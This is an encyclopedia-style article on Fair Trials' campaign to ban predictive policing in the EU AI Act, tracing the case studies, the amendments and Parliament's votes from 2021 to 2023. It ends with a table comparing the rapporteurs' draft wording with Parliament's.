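# Fair Trials' campaign for a predictive policing ban in the EU AI Act

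## What Fair Trials wanted banned, and why (April to December 2021)

Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to forecast who will commit crime or where it will happen, so that police or courts can act on the forecast. From 2021 to 2023 Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation with offices in London, Brussels and Washington, campaigned for a ban on it in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. EU lawmakers adopted a much narrower ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*, it covers individual crime-risk assessments only where they are based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality.

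Fair Trials researches criminal justice systems, supports court cases and lobbies for changes in the law. *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears* (Neslen, 2021) described it as partly EU-funded. Fair Trials' main partner in the campaign was European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups that was already pressing for a ban on facial recognition in public places.

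Only the European Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The bill then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing by Parliament's researchers, lists the two institutions as equals for this bill. Inside Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member (MEP) who drafts its amendments, and the other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate over them. The committee votes first, then all MEPs vote in plenary. Once the Council has settled its version, negotiators from both institutions meet the Commission in closed talks, called the trilogue, and both institutions must approve whatever is agreed there. A ban that Parliament adds can therefore be removed in the trilogue. The AI Act went first to Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO), with the Italian social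 democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur. The civil liberties committee (LIBE) and a second rapporteur, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, joined later.

### Scores and maps

Person-based prediction gives a named individual or a group of people a risk score or a place on a list. Place-based prediction maps areas where crime is likely, without naming anyone. *Automating Injustice*, which Fair Trials published on 9 September 2021, has examples of both.

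Dutch police have used ProKid, a person-based system, on children since 2011. It uses a child's recorded contact with the police as a suspect, victim or witness, together with the home address and the records of parents and others who live there. It gives each child a colour, from white (no sign of risk) through yellow and orange to red. Police then register and monitor the child and refer the family to youth care services. The Crime Anticipation System, which Dutch police have run nationwide since 2017, is place-based. It forecasts crime in each area from past crimes, the distance to the nearest known offender and neighbourhood statistics such as incomes, benefits and family size. Police use forecasts of this sort to decide where to send officers. Until 2017 the system's inputs included the number of "non-Western" residents.

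A law against scoring people need not touch the maps at all, and much of the later argument over wording turned on this.

### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), published on 21 April, sorted AI systems by risk. Article 5 banned a few uses outright, but crime prediction was not among them. The bans covered harmful manipulation, exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, social scoring by public authorities and, with broad exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public spaces.

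The Commission put crime prediction in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses that the law would allow under conditions. Point 6, on law enforcement, covered "individual risk assessments of natural persons" for the risk of "offending or reoffending". It also covered systems for "predicting the occurrence or reoccurrence of an actual or potential criminal offence" by profiling people or by assessing the personality traits or past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups. It also listed "crime analytics", the search of large data sets for hidden patterns concerning people. Because all these entries depend on data about people, a burglary map based only on the times and places of past break-ins would arguably have escaped even the high-risk duties.

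Those duties included risk management, good-quality data, documentation and human oversight. In general, developers would check their own compliance; only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, objected that this left developers too much discretion over politically charged questions. Sarah Chander of EDRi gave an example in Computer Weekly's *NGO Fair Trials calls on EU to ban predictive policing systems* (2021), saying that a police force asked for high-quality data would offer its own operational records because it trusts them.

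The EU's data protection authorities asked for wider bans before Fair Trials did. In June 2021, a joint opinion on the bill by the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on recognising people by their features in public spaces (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The authorities also wanted to prohibit systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending, according to EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*.

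### What *Automating Injustice* documents

Fair Trials also wrote up thirteen case studies from the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, England and Wales, and Ukraine, using public sources, freedom of information requests, published studies and interviews with affected people, lawyers and other experts. Only nine of the cases come from EU member states, four in all, and five of those nine are Dutch. Fair Trials chose the cases partly for the harm they showed, so they are weak evidence of how common such systems were across the 27 countries that the AI Act would bind.

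Amsterdam's city government, police and social services started the Top 600 list in 2012 to identify the young people over 16 most likely to commit "high impact" crimes such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. The criteria include an arrest for such a crime in the past five years and repeated contact with prosecutors ending in a sentence. People on the list get home visits, fast prosecution even for minor offences, and demands for heavier penalties, along with offers of care. In January 2020 the list held 469 names. More than a third of the boys on it were of Moroccan descent, according to the Dutch broadcaster NPO. Officials revise the list every six months, and a person comes off only after a year without arrest for certain violent crimes. The lawyer Eline Groenendaal said police pick up one of her clients whenever they are looking for a street robber, though he has never been convicted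 of street robbery. They usually release him a day later, but each arrest helps to keep him on the list.

Neslen interviewed Damien Sardjoe, who has the same surname as a mother quoted by Fair Trials. Sardjoe said police put him on the list when he was 14, below the age Fair Trials gives for it. He had already been arrested twice for street robbery. He said police then raided his home whenever a crime happened nearby, and he came to think he "might as well do criminal stuff". When Neslen asked about the scheme, the police and the city each referred him to the other.

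All this is good evidence that the list hurt people, but weaker evidence about algorithms. A clerk could apply most of the published criteria by hand, although Dutch police also mention a score from a risk assessment instrument in their wider programme. Fair Trials translates one criterion as an appearance before a "bankruptcy judge" and argues from this that the list targets people with money troubles. That may be a mistranslation. The Dutch title *rechter-commissaris* can mean either the judge who supervises bankruptcies or the examining magistrate before whom police bring suspects, and the magistrate seems more likely in a list of arrests and sentences. The Moroccan-Dutch share does not prove discrimination by itself, because Fair Trials had no figures for people who met the criteria but were left off the list.

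Delia, formerly KeyCrime, mixes the two types of prediction. Its developer built it with police in Milan from 2008 to link crimes committed by the same person or gang and to forecast where and when they will strike next. It uses a claimed 1.5 million variables, including witnesses' descriptions of build, accent and clothing, video footage and police reports. The developer called data on offenders' ethnicity "essential" and said the accuracy of the forecasts was "unimportant". The company does not publish that accuracy. Fair Trials documents the data Delia uses and the lack of any published test. It infers that the results discriminate, but gives no figures on whom the Milan police stopped or arrested because of Delia.

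SKALA, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, is purely place-based. Police tested it from 2015 to 2017 and then extended it to 16 major departments, which made it the largest predictive policing system in Germany. It forecasts burglary and car theft in residential areas from crime reports, weather, geography and demographic data bought from a marketing company. Officers respond to the forecasts with patrols, traffic checks and covert surveillance. The state's police evaluated SKALA in 2018 and found "no robust statistical results" to show an effect on arrests or burglaries. That finding counts against its usefulness, but Fair Trials has no evidence of bias specific to SKALA.

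The error rates Fair Trials cites also need careful reading. An evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry found only 1,542 of 2,444 ProKid risk classifications correct, a serious failing for a tool that sends families to child protection. HART, a reoffending tool in Durham, England, was 62 per cent accurate. Fair Trials calls this little better than a guess, but HART sorts people into three classes, and random guessing among equally common classes would be right about a third of the time. A stronger criticism is that HART's "high risk" label was correct in only 52 per cent of cases, and that its designers deliberately preferred to overstate risk.

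### Why safeguards would not do

In September 2021 Fair Trials asked for a ban on any use of AI or automated decision-making by police and courts "to predict, profile or assess people's risk or likelihood of 'criminal' behaviour". It would have let other AI and automated systems in criminal justice continue under strict rules. When Fair Trials launched the report, Griff Ferris, its legal and policy officer, said oversight of predictive systems was "not sufficient". Fair Trials based its case for going beyond safeguards on the data, the presumption of innocence, and secrecy.

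Fair Trials argues that police data is a record of what police do. If officers stop one group more often, that group fills the database, the model predicts more crime from it, and patrols guided by those predictions add new entries. Removing ethnicity from the data does not help much, because postcodes or benefit claims can stand in for it, and removing every such proxy can leave the model useless. The argument is strongest for records that police generate on their own initiative. In England and Wales, officers in 2019/20 stopped and searched Black people more than nine times as often as white people, and 76 per cent of all searches led to no further action. West Midlands Police nonetheless fed search records into a predictive model. The argument is weaker for burglary, because victims usually report it themselves. Some burglaries go unreported, but a map of reported burglaries does not simply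 show where police have patrolled.

Fair Trials also cites a Spanish case in which researchers compared machine-learning models with SAVRY, a risk assessment of young offenders that leaves the final judgment to professionals. The models predicted reoffending more accurately, but among people who did not reoffend, they misclassified foreigners as high-risk at almost twice the rate of Spaniards. A more accurate forecast is therefore not always a fairer one. A bias test would at least have revealed the problem, but those who want safeguards and those who want a ban disagree about whether testing could have fixed it.

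Fair Trials acknowledges that the presumption of innocence may not legally cover predictive policing. The European Court of Human Rights has generally held that the presumption does not apply to measures taken before a charge, and that preventive surveillance is not a criminal penalty. The EU directive protects suspects and accused persons, and it is unclear whether someone with a risk score is either. The remaining argument is moral. The state should not treat people as near-criminals for acts they have not committed, least of all because of who their relatives or neighbours are. Police do act before guilt is proven, but ordinarily because they suspect someone of a particular offence, and a score can replace that suspicion with a person's resemblance to others. This is a serious objection to predictions about individuals but a much weaker one to predictions about places, at least until officers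 start treating everyone in a marked area as a suspect.

Secrecy is the weakest argument for a ban. Companies protect their software as a trade secret, some models are too complex for their own operators to explain, and people often never learn that a score played a part, so they cannot contest it. Disclosure and notification would address much of this, and Fair Trials demands those remedies for other systems. Fair Trials replies that human review tends to become a formality because officials defer to a computer's output. Existing EU data protection law restricts decisions taken "solely" by automated means, so it does not cover the many cases where a score heavily influences an official's decision.

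Defenders of predictive policing compare it with officers' unaided judgment. Brian MacDonald, chief executive of the American company formerly called PredPol, told Neslen that open, auditable data on crime hotspots would always beat officers' "intuition". Fair Trials' own sources give him some support. A 2012 study for the Amsterdam police found that officers openly chose whom to stop by ethnicity, with no algorithm involved. Defenders also say that prediction makes policing more efficient by sending a limited number of officers to the right streets at the right hours. The European record on this was poor. Besides the SKALA result, an independent study of Precobs, a burglary forecasting system in Bavaria, found no significant influence on crime rates. That does not prove the system had no effect, but police forces had introduced these tools on the promise that they would reduce crime.

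### Parliament takes a position

In June 2021, more than two months before *Automating Injustice* came out, LIBE voted 36 to 24 to adopt a draft resolution on AI in criminal justice by the Bulgarian social democrat Petar Vitanov. The resolution was non-binding and separate from the AI Act. Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* lists a ban on "behavioural policing" among the draft's demands.

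Fair Trials could still influence the plenary. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, tabled an amendment to drop the opposition to predictive policing and let police use it with "the utmost caution" (Computer Weekly, *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*, 2021). On 4 October, EDRi, Fair Trials and 38 other groups wrote to MEPs urging them to reject this and two other EPP amendments. In that day's debate, Vitanov said that "the very purpose of the systems undermines the fundamental right to be presumed innocent", which he took almost word for word from *Automating Injustice*. Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI* prints his speech. Benifei, who would draft Parliament's position on the AI Act itself, also spoke against predictive techniques.

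On the other side, the EPP's Tom Vandenkendelaere said it was too easy to call for bans without considering what police officers face. Rogal (2021) reported in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* that home affairs commissioner Ylva Johansson credited AI with the swift capture of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries. Her example concerned a crime that had already happened, so it supports using AI for investigation rather than prediction.

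MEPs voted the amendments down and passed the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's record. All but seven EPP members who took part opposed it. Paragraph 24 of the resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), is milder than the headlines suggested. Elsewhere in the resolution Parliament "calls for a ban", for instance on AI that proposes judicial decisions, but here it only "opposes" police use of AI to make "behavioural predictions on individuals or groups" in order to identify likely offenders. The paragraph lists location as one of the data sources, but the predictions are about people, so its literal wording doesn't cover a forecast about a street. The reasoning also has one weak point, which is that MEPs fault predictive policing for confusing correlation with cause, then attribute a fall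 in crime in New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to those cities' decisions to give it up.

The proposed ban became broader on 30 November, when civil society groups issued a joint statement on the whole AI Act. Fair Trials drafted it with EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021) lists 115 signatories at the launch, and the number later reached 123. The groups wanted Article 5 to prohibit police and criminal justice authorities from using AI to make "predictions, profiles or risk assessments for the purpose of predicting crimes". This wording dropped the phrase "people's risk", which had tied Fair Trials' September demand to individuals, so it could cover maps of predicted crime as well as personal risk scores. The statement also proposed several other bans, and its nine goals ranged from disability access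 to energy use. A separate statement on predictive policing followed in March 2022.

Governments were moving in the opposite direction. In a compromise text of November 2021, the Council of the EU removed police "crime analytics" from the high-risk list. Campaigners wanted this use banned, but the change would exempt it from the rules for high-risk systems.

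## The joint demand and the rapporteurs' draft (January to June 2022)

Before Fair Trials called for a ban on crime prediction, it mainly wanted safeguards, which it set out in an undated policy paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*. Its website files the paper under January 2022, but the paper was probably written in 2020. It discusses the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, an early outline of EU policy on AI, and never mentions the AI Act proposal of April 2021.

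At that point Fair Trials wanted an outright ban only on automated decisions with serious effects, such as those that put people in custody, give them a criminal record or set their sentence. It wanted the EU to ban risk assessments of individuals unless member states collected criminal justice data broken down by race, because nobody can test a system for racial bias without such data. Most member states did not have the data and some forbade its collection, so the condition would have amounted to a ban in much of the EU unless governments changed their rules.

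Where systems remained in use, Fair Trials wanted independent tests for bias before and after police or courts adopted them. Testers could, for example, run a system alongside real cases without letting it influence them. Authorities would have to tell defendants whenever a system might have affected a decision, and explain it in terms a layperson could follow. Tools for deciding on pre-trial detention would have to favour release. Fair Trials also wanted officials to feel free to overrule a score. It criticised Avon and Somerset Police in England, where officers reportedly had to record and explain each disagreement with a predictive tool, because this made it easier to agree. Fair Trials did see a good use for AI in finding patterns of error or discrimination in past decisions by police and judges.

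By August 2021 Fair Trials treated bias tests, disclosure and a right to challenge as the minimum if lawmakers refused a ban. Its response to the Commission's consultation on the bill, *EU Commission 'AI Act' Consultation* (2021), asked for the ban in Article 5 and noted again that the data for bias tests was "severely lacking" in the EU. It also asked lawmakers to prohibit systems that use historic data to predict crime in "geographic or physical locations" for police decisions. A month later, the demand in *Automating Injustice* mentioned only people's risk, but the idea of banning crime maps evidently came from Fair Trials and was not added later by partner organisations.

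Fair Trials suggested building the ban from Annex III, the Commission's list of high-risk uses. It chose five of the seven entries on law enforcement (citing them as point 7, though they are in point 6) and one on the courts. Some of these have little to do with prediction, such as the entry on software that evaluates the reliability of evidence and the courts entry, which covers systems that help judges research facts and law.

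### The statement of 1 March 2022

On 1 March 2022 Fair Trials, EDRi and other groups published a joint statement on this ban alone, whereas the November statement had covered the whole bill. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), one of the signatories, hosts it as *Civil Society Calls on the EU to Prohibit Predictive and Profiling AI*. The groups wanted the Council, Parliament and national governments to use Article 5 to ban "predictive and profiling AI systems" in policing and criminal justice. They did not specify targets in that demand, but made clear elsewhere that they meant predictions about "individuals, groups and areas or locations", and that the ban should cover sentencing and probation. They offered no draft clause, so lawmakers would have had to decide what counts as a prediction or a profile.

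The groups gave three grounds for a ban: discrimination and over-policing, the right to liberty and a fair trial, and the lack of transparency and remedies. Most of the reasoning came from *Automating Injustice*. On fair trial rights, they also complained that predictive systems move serious decisions, including some on child protection, from judges to administrators. ProKid, the Dutch system that scores children, fits this description because the police themselves refer families to youth care services.

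The groups' claim about discrimination went further than their evidence. They wrote that bias is so ingrained in policing that "all such systems" will reinforce it, but Fair Trials had documented biased results for only some of the systems it studied. The groups' argument about transparency supports regulation at least as well as a ban, and one signatory seems to have seen it that way. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of the Barcelona algorithm auditors Eticas, explained her organisation's signature in Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*. She said AI should not expand into high-risk areas "unless a regulatory ecosystem is in place", a condition absent from the text Eticas signed.

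The signatories included Human Rights Watch, anti-racism networks, organisations for Roma and disabled people, and two lawyers' bodies, the ECBA and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE). The lawyers' bodies gave the fair trial argument some professional authority, because defence lawyers would have to contest these scores in practice.

Published counts of the signatories differ because groups kept joining. Computer Weekly reported 38, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Call for ban on use of AI systems in law enforcement* (2022) gave 41 on 3 March. The ECBA's copy and Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* both list 45. Pingen's *45 Civil Society Organisations Call for Prohibition of Predictive and Profiling AI* (2022) still gave that number on 26 April. A later list in Fair Trials' *AI Act* has 52 names, although its opening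 line gives the total as 51. The seven additions include Amnesty Tech and the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net.

### What Amendment 76 would have banned

On 20 April, seven weeks after the statement, the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, released their *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2022), 161 pages of proposed changes to the bill that included a ban on predictive policing. Fair Trials had already seen a leaked copy and announced the ban in a press release, *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI*. The headline was premature because neither committee had voted. A second press release, *Leading European Parliament figures agree to ban predictive policing and justice AI*, more accurately attributed the support to the two MEPs.

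Amendment 76 would have added one long clause to Article 5:

- It forbids "placing on the market, putting into service or use", so it binds companies that sell a system as well as authorities that run it. It does not mention the police. Read literally, it would apply to courts, prisons and private firms too.
- It covers only an "AI system". Amsterdam's Top 600 list, with its largely clerical criteria, might have escaped on this ground.
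- The core of the ban is "individual risk assessments of natural persons" that estimate someone's risk of "offending or reoffending". ProKid's coloured labels for children are of this kind, and so are the scores of a reoffending tool like HART.
- The clause goes on to "predicting the occurrence or reoccurrence of an actual or potential criminal offence". The grammar leaves it unclear whether this is a separate ban or just another purpose of individual assessments. If it is separate, it could catch Delia, the Milan system that forecasts the next crime of a particular robber or gang, even where Delia scores nobody.
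- Such a prediction has to rest on "profiling of a natural person" or on "personality traits and characteristics or past criminal behaviour", whether of individuals or of groups. Any one of these is enough, so a tool that used nothing but past convictions would be illegal. The word "solely", which narrows the ban in the final law, does not appear.

A forecast about a street falls outside the clause because it does not assess a person and usually does not draw on anyone's profile or record. The German burglary system SKALA would therefore have stayed legal. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System is a harder case because one of its inputs is the distance to the nearest known offender, which depends on that person's past behaviour. A court might have had to decide whether that was enough to bring the system under the clause. Sunde (2022), in *AI-based Law Enforcement Online*, puts predictions about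 places among the low-risk uses that the bill did not regulate.

Benifei and Tudorache took their wording from the Commission, not from the campaign. They moved two entries on the high-risk list, points 6(a) and 6(e) of Annex III, to Article 5 almost unchanged. Fair Trials had recommended this method in August 2021, for a longer list of entries. But two months before that, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for a ban on assessing people's risk of offending, and moving an existing entry is the easiest way to draft a ban.

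The rapporteurs' justification is no more conclusive. They wrote that predictive policing "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence" and carries "a particular risk of discrimination". Discrimination and the presumption of innocence are central to the March statement. Human dignity does not appear there, but the Commission had already listed it among the values that banned practices contradict.

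Fair Trials claimed some credit, saying that the ban followed "our call" and wide support from rights, racial equality and lawyers' groups. Its press releases mention no meeting with Benifei or Tudorache and no letter to them, but press releases rarely describe lobbying. Someone with access to the draft leaked it, but that does not show that Fair Trials helped to write it. Benifei had spoken against predictive techniques in the plenary debate of October 2021, so the March statement cannot have first persuaded him, though *Automating Injustice* came out before that debate. The two rapporteurs could also agree on the ban. They left remote biometric identification out of the draft because they could not settle their differences over it, according to Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*.

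### Calls to widen the ban

The campaigners welcomed the amendment but immediately asked for a broader ban. Griff Ferris of Fair Trials called it "a huge step" but wanted the ban to include systems that target areas. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Computer Weekly that it was "a landmark step in European digital policy", but regretted that police could still profile neighbourhoods. The digital rights group Access Now complained in *EU Parliament's draft of AI Act* that the rapporteurs had left out "location- and group-based" prediction. It was only partly right about groups, because the amendment does mention them as a source of data on past behaviour. However, a system that rated a whole gang as dangerous without rating its members might still have escaped the ban.

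In early May the coalition behind the November statement assessed the entire draft in *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*. It wrote that the ban would "arguably" miss place-based systems, which it called "equally harmful". It argued that these systems repeat old patterns of policing, bring more surveillance to racialised and working-class communities, and challenge the presumption of innocence "on a collective basis". The point about innocence is a stretch, because the presumption protects individuals whom the state might treat as guilty, not neighbourhoods. The point about surveillance is stronger, because if police may not score the young men of a district but may flag the district itself, they can end up stopping many of the same people.

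The coalition also welcomed the draft's new rights. People affected by an AI system could complain to a national authority and seek a remedy, and users of high-risk systems would have to tell people when a system helped to make a decision about them. This partly met another request in the March statement, for effective ways to contest police systems, including those outside the ban. But the signatories had wanted people to be able to bring these challenges within criminal procedure, so that someone in custody could get immediate relief. A complaint to a national authority would not obviously achieve that.

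That month the groups also turned their demands into amendments. EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* lists fifteen papers on subjects from emotion recognition to technical standards. Fair Trials worked on the policing paper, *Prohibit predictive policing and profiling AI systems in law enforcement*, with EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and three other organisations. They kept the March statement's scope of individuals, groups and locations, and most of its reasoning. They wrote that "no number of safeguards, short of a full statutory prohibition" would protect people. Fair Trials had used almost the same sentence in its response of August 2021.

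Members of the legal affairs committee (JURI) had already tabled amendments to prohibit police use of AI for profiling, prediction and risk assessment, according to Fair Trials, which did not name them. A majority for a ban was still uncertain. Computer Weekly noted that two weeks after Parliament opposed predictive policing in October 2021, it voted to widen the mandate of the EU police agency Europol, which would let it develop AI tools. The two lead committees, IMCO and LIBE, planned to discuss the draft on 11 May and to vote at the end of November 2022.

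### The objection from online policing

Access Now had described the rapporteurs' Amendment 76 as a partial ban, but Inger Marie Sunde, a professor at the Norwegian Police University College, called it a blanket prohibition that "seems too sweeping". Both descriptions are fair, because the clause covers only predictions about people but bans those without exception. By contrast, the Commission's ban on live biometric identification let police use the technology in three defined situations with prior authorisation.

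Sunde argues that officers have fewer ways to be present and intervene online than on the street, and that AI can do things online that no officer could do by hand. One example she gives is a police chatbot that might single out possible offenders. She would class such a tool as high-risk and let police use it, subject to the Act's duties and existing data protection law, which already requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Norway's Police Directorate partly funded the project behind her article, but European police chiefs shared her concern. In a joint declaration on 24 May 2022, which she quotes, they warned that the new rules "could seriously affect police work".

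It is unclear how much of this work Amendment 76 would have stopped. If a chatbot flags a message that is itself a crime, the police are detecting an offence rather than predicting one. The rapporteurs also left unchanged a separate high-risk entry on profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting offences. But their clause refers to predicting an "actual or potential" offence, which makes the distinction less clear. A chatbot that picked out users because they wrote like known offenders would be doing something much like the profiling the rapporteurs wanted to forbid. A sentence separating detection from prediction would have answered much of Sunde's objection.

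The coalition did not reply to Sunde, but it held that no safeguards could make such systems acceptable, which ruled out her proposal. Its best evidence came from street policing, where past stops and arrests distort the data. A model trained on chat logs would not necessarily have that distortion, but it would still put people under suspicion because they resemble others. So for online tools, the case for a ban without exceptions depended mostly on the presumption of innocence.

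Member state governments were closer to Sunde's view. As she noted, the Council's compromise text of November 2021 kept predictions about individuals on the high-risk list, where the Commission had put them. If MEPs adopted Amendment 76, they would still have to defend it against the Council in the trilogue.

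## The public campaign and Parliament's votes (January to June 2023)

At the start of 2023, the ban was still a proposal from the two rapporteurs. The IMCO and LIBE committees had planned to vote in November 2022, but Parliament's political groups were still negotiating over the AI Act. The delay left time for a public campaign, and on 31 January Fair Trials launched *Will predictive systems profile you as a criminal?*, an online quiz of ten yes-or-no questions that gives each user a mock risk level.

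### The mock prediction tool

At the launch, Fair Trials said each question matched data that police and other criminal justice authorities in Europe use. Its list of such data includes education, family background, use of public services, ethnicity, nationality, credit ratings and contact with the police, even as a victim. Techdirt's *Predictive Policing Makes Everyone A Suspect, Even EU Officials* paraphrases six of the questions, which ask whether the user attended more than one school, has a low credit rating, has witnessed a crime, has received government benefits, belongs to a minority, or has ever spoken to the police.

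*Automating Injustice* describes systems that use several of these inputs. ProKid counts contact with the police as a witness, Delia uses ethnicity, and the Dutch Crime Anticipation System uses benefit claims, though only as a neighbourhood statistic. The origin of the questions on schools and credit ratings is less clear. The quiz asks one adult about all of these inputs, although ProKid is for children and the Crime Anticipation System is for neighbourhoods.

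Each "yes" scores one point. Up to three points make a user "low" risk, four or five "medium", and six or more "high". For example, a woman who has never been suspected of anything may have changed schools when her parents moved, once received child benefit, and given the police a statement after seeing a street robbery. If she answers "no" to everything else, she has four points and is a medium risk. The robbery accounts for two of them, because witnessing a crime and speaking to the police are separate questions. If she also belongs to an ethnic minority and has a poor credit rating, she becomes a high risk.

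Fair Trials set the thresholds itself, and they were low enough that someone who answered each question by tossing a coin would be rated medium or high risk about 83 per cent of the time.

Fair Trials then asked users to email their MEPs in support of a ban. In February it reported in *MEPs among those profiled as ‘at risk’ of future criminal behaviour* that five MEPs had come out as "medium risk": Karen Melchior, Cornelia Ernst, Tiemo Wölken, Petar Vitanov and Patrick Breyer. Fair Trials did not record anyone's answers, so it presumably learned these results from the MEPs themselves, and it has no figures on how the public scored.

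Vitanov, who had drafted Parliament's 2021 resolution, said he grew up in a poor neighbourhood and "the algorithm profiled me as a potential criminal". Melchior, a Danish liberal, was "not surprised" by her rating, because an automated system's output depends on the inputs it is designed to use. According to The Next Web's *Predictive policing project shows even EU lawmakers can be targets* (2023), the politicians invited to take the quiz came from the social democrats, the liberals, the Greens and the Left. The article does not list the EPP, which had tried in 2021 to keep predictive policing available to the police. The quiz gave sympathetic MEPs a personal story, but there is no sign that it changed an opponent's mind.

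Members of the public sent more than 1,000 emails through the site, fewer than two per MEP in the 705-seat Parliament. Birgit Sippel, Kim van Sparrentak, Tineke Strik and Monica Semedo also shared the quiz and backed a ban. Computer Weekly's *Mock crime prediction tool profiles MEPs as potential criminals* wrongly listed all four among the MEPs the quiz had rated as a risk. Sippel and van Sparrentak had already spoken against predictive policing in Fair Trials' launch announcement, so the quiz results cannot have persuaded them to oppose it.

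Most coverage of the quiz was in the technology press. The Next Web reported on it on 22 February, and Techdirt took its account of the MEPs from that article. The Next Web spent one sentence on the argument that predictive policing can be more accurate, objective and effective than traditional methods. It concluded that supporters had a new reason to reconsider because "the tech can also target them". But the quiz was not police technology, and the MEPs it had rated were hardly supporters of predictive policing.

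The quiz makes it easy to see how ordinary circumstances become risk factors, but it cannot measure how accurate or biased a real system is. To measure accuracy, researchers must compare predictions with what people later did. Measuring bias also requires comparing the errors across groups, as in the Spanish study of young offenders. Real systems may also weight their inputs, so having witnessed a crime might count for very little in one system and a lot in another.

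Griff Ferris of Fair Trials spoke of "widespread evidence" that predictive systems lead to injustice and reinforce discrimination. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was more cautious. *FRA Report on Use of AI in Predictive Policing* (Pingen, 2023) summarises the agency's December 2022 report, which described algorithmic bias as under-researched and evidence-based assessments as lacking. The lack of research does not show that the systems are unbiased, but a quiz could not supply the missing evidence.

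### The run-up to the committee vote

Computer Weekly expected the committees to vote at the end of March and noted that the draft ban still did not cover place-based systems. In April the campaigners tried again to have these systems included, in European Digital Rights' joint statement *European Parliament*, which Fair Trials and 13 other organisations drafted. They asked MEPs to prohibit "all forms of predictive and profiling systems" in law enforcement and criminal justice, adding in brackets "location / place-based and person-based". The statement has 75 signatories (its list has 76 entries, but Fair Trials appears twice). A ban on crime prediction was one of five in the statement, which also included demands on complaints, remedies and public registration, but again no draft clause.

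The political groups reached a common position on 27 April, after the committee vote had been postponed several times, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. On 10 May, the day before the vote, Fair Trials urged MEPs to support CA 11, the compromise amendment that contained the ban. A compromise amendment is a single text that the groups negotiate to replace their competing proposals.

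Fair Trials' *Key EU Parliament votes tomorrow on major AI law* cites precedents from Germany and the United States. According to Fair Trials, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had found automated police surveillance and data analysis software unconstitutional, because of potential discrimination and the right to informational self-determination (a person's right to decide what happens to their data). The ruling was a useful precedent for arguing that such software can violate basic rights. But data analysis covers much more than crime prediction, since police can search existing records for links between suspects without forecasting anything.

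The American precedents were closer to what Fair Trials wanted. New Orleans, Oakland, Santa Cruz and Pittsburgh had all banned or restricted predictive policing. But city rules bind only local authorities, while a ban in the AI Act would also stop companies from selling the systems anywhere in the EU. Fair Trials added that other police forces in the United States and Britain had stopped using predictive systems, mostly because they didn't work. Their failure is a good reason not to buy the current products, but it would not justify banning better ones.

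Fair Trials could also quote both rapporteurs. Tudorache said that predictive policing goes against the presumption of innocence and that "we do not want it in Europe". Benifei told a LIBE debate that predictive techniques carry "a huge risk of discrimination" and that there is a "lack of evidence about how accurate they actually are". Neither distinguished between scoring people and mapping places, although their draft had covered only the scoring of people.

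### The votes of 11 May and 14 June

The committees adopted the rapporteurs' report, including the ban, on 11 May. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* and the European Parliament's press release both give the result as 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. But the roll call in Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists only 83 names in favour.

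These figures are for the whole report, not for CA 11. Cornelia Ernst had taken the quiz, and Computer Weekly listed her among the ban's supporters, but she and three other members of the Left voted against the report. Of the 29 EPP members who took part, 26 voted for it, although nearly all of their group had opposed the 2021 resolution. They may have changed their minds about predictive policing or accepted the ban as part of a larger deal, but the roll call doesn't show which.

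*Artificial intelligence act* records that MEPs adopted Parliament's position in plenary on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This too was a vote on the whole text. MEPs voted separately on some contested points, but HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) does not list the crime prediction ban, Amendment 224, among them. The EPP concentrated on remote biometric identification, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports that its amendments on this failed. The EPP had forced a vote on predictive policing in 2021 but apparently did not do so again, which suggests that most of the group had come to tolerate the ban, at least as an opening position for negotiations with the Council. Those talks began the same evening.

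In its reaction to the committee vote, *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing*, Fair Trials called the ban the first major one worldwide, although it was not yet law.

### What point (da) covered

Amendment 224 would have added the ban to Article 5 as point (da). Like the rapporteurs' Amendment 76, it applied to selling AI systems as well as using them, and it did not mention the police. The text that the European Parliament adopted differs from the rapporteurs' draft in three main places:

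| | Rapporteurs' draft, April 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | "individual risk assessments of natural persons" | "risk assessments of natural persons or groups thereof" |
| What is predicted | "an actual or potential criminal offence" | "an actual or potential criminal or administrative offence" |
| Personal traits used | "personality traits and characteristics" | "personality traits and characteristics, including the person's location" |

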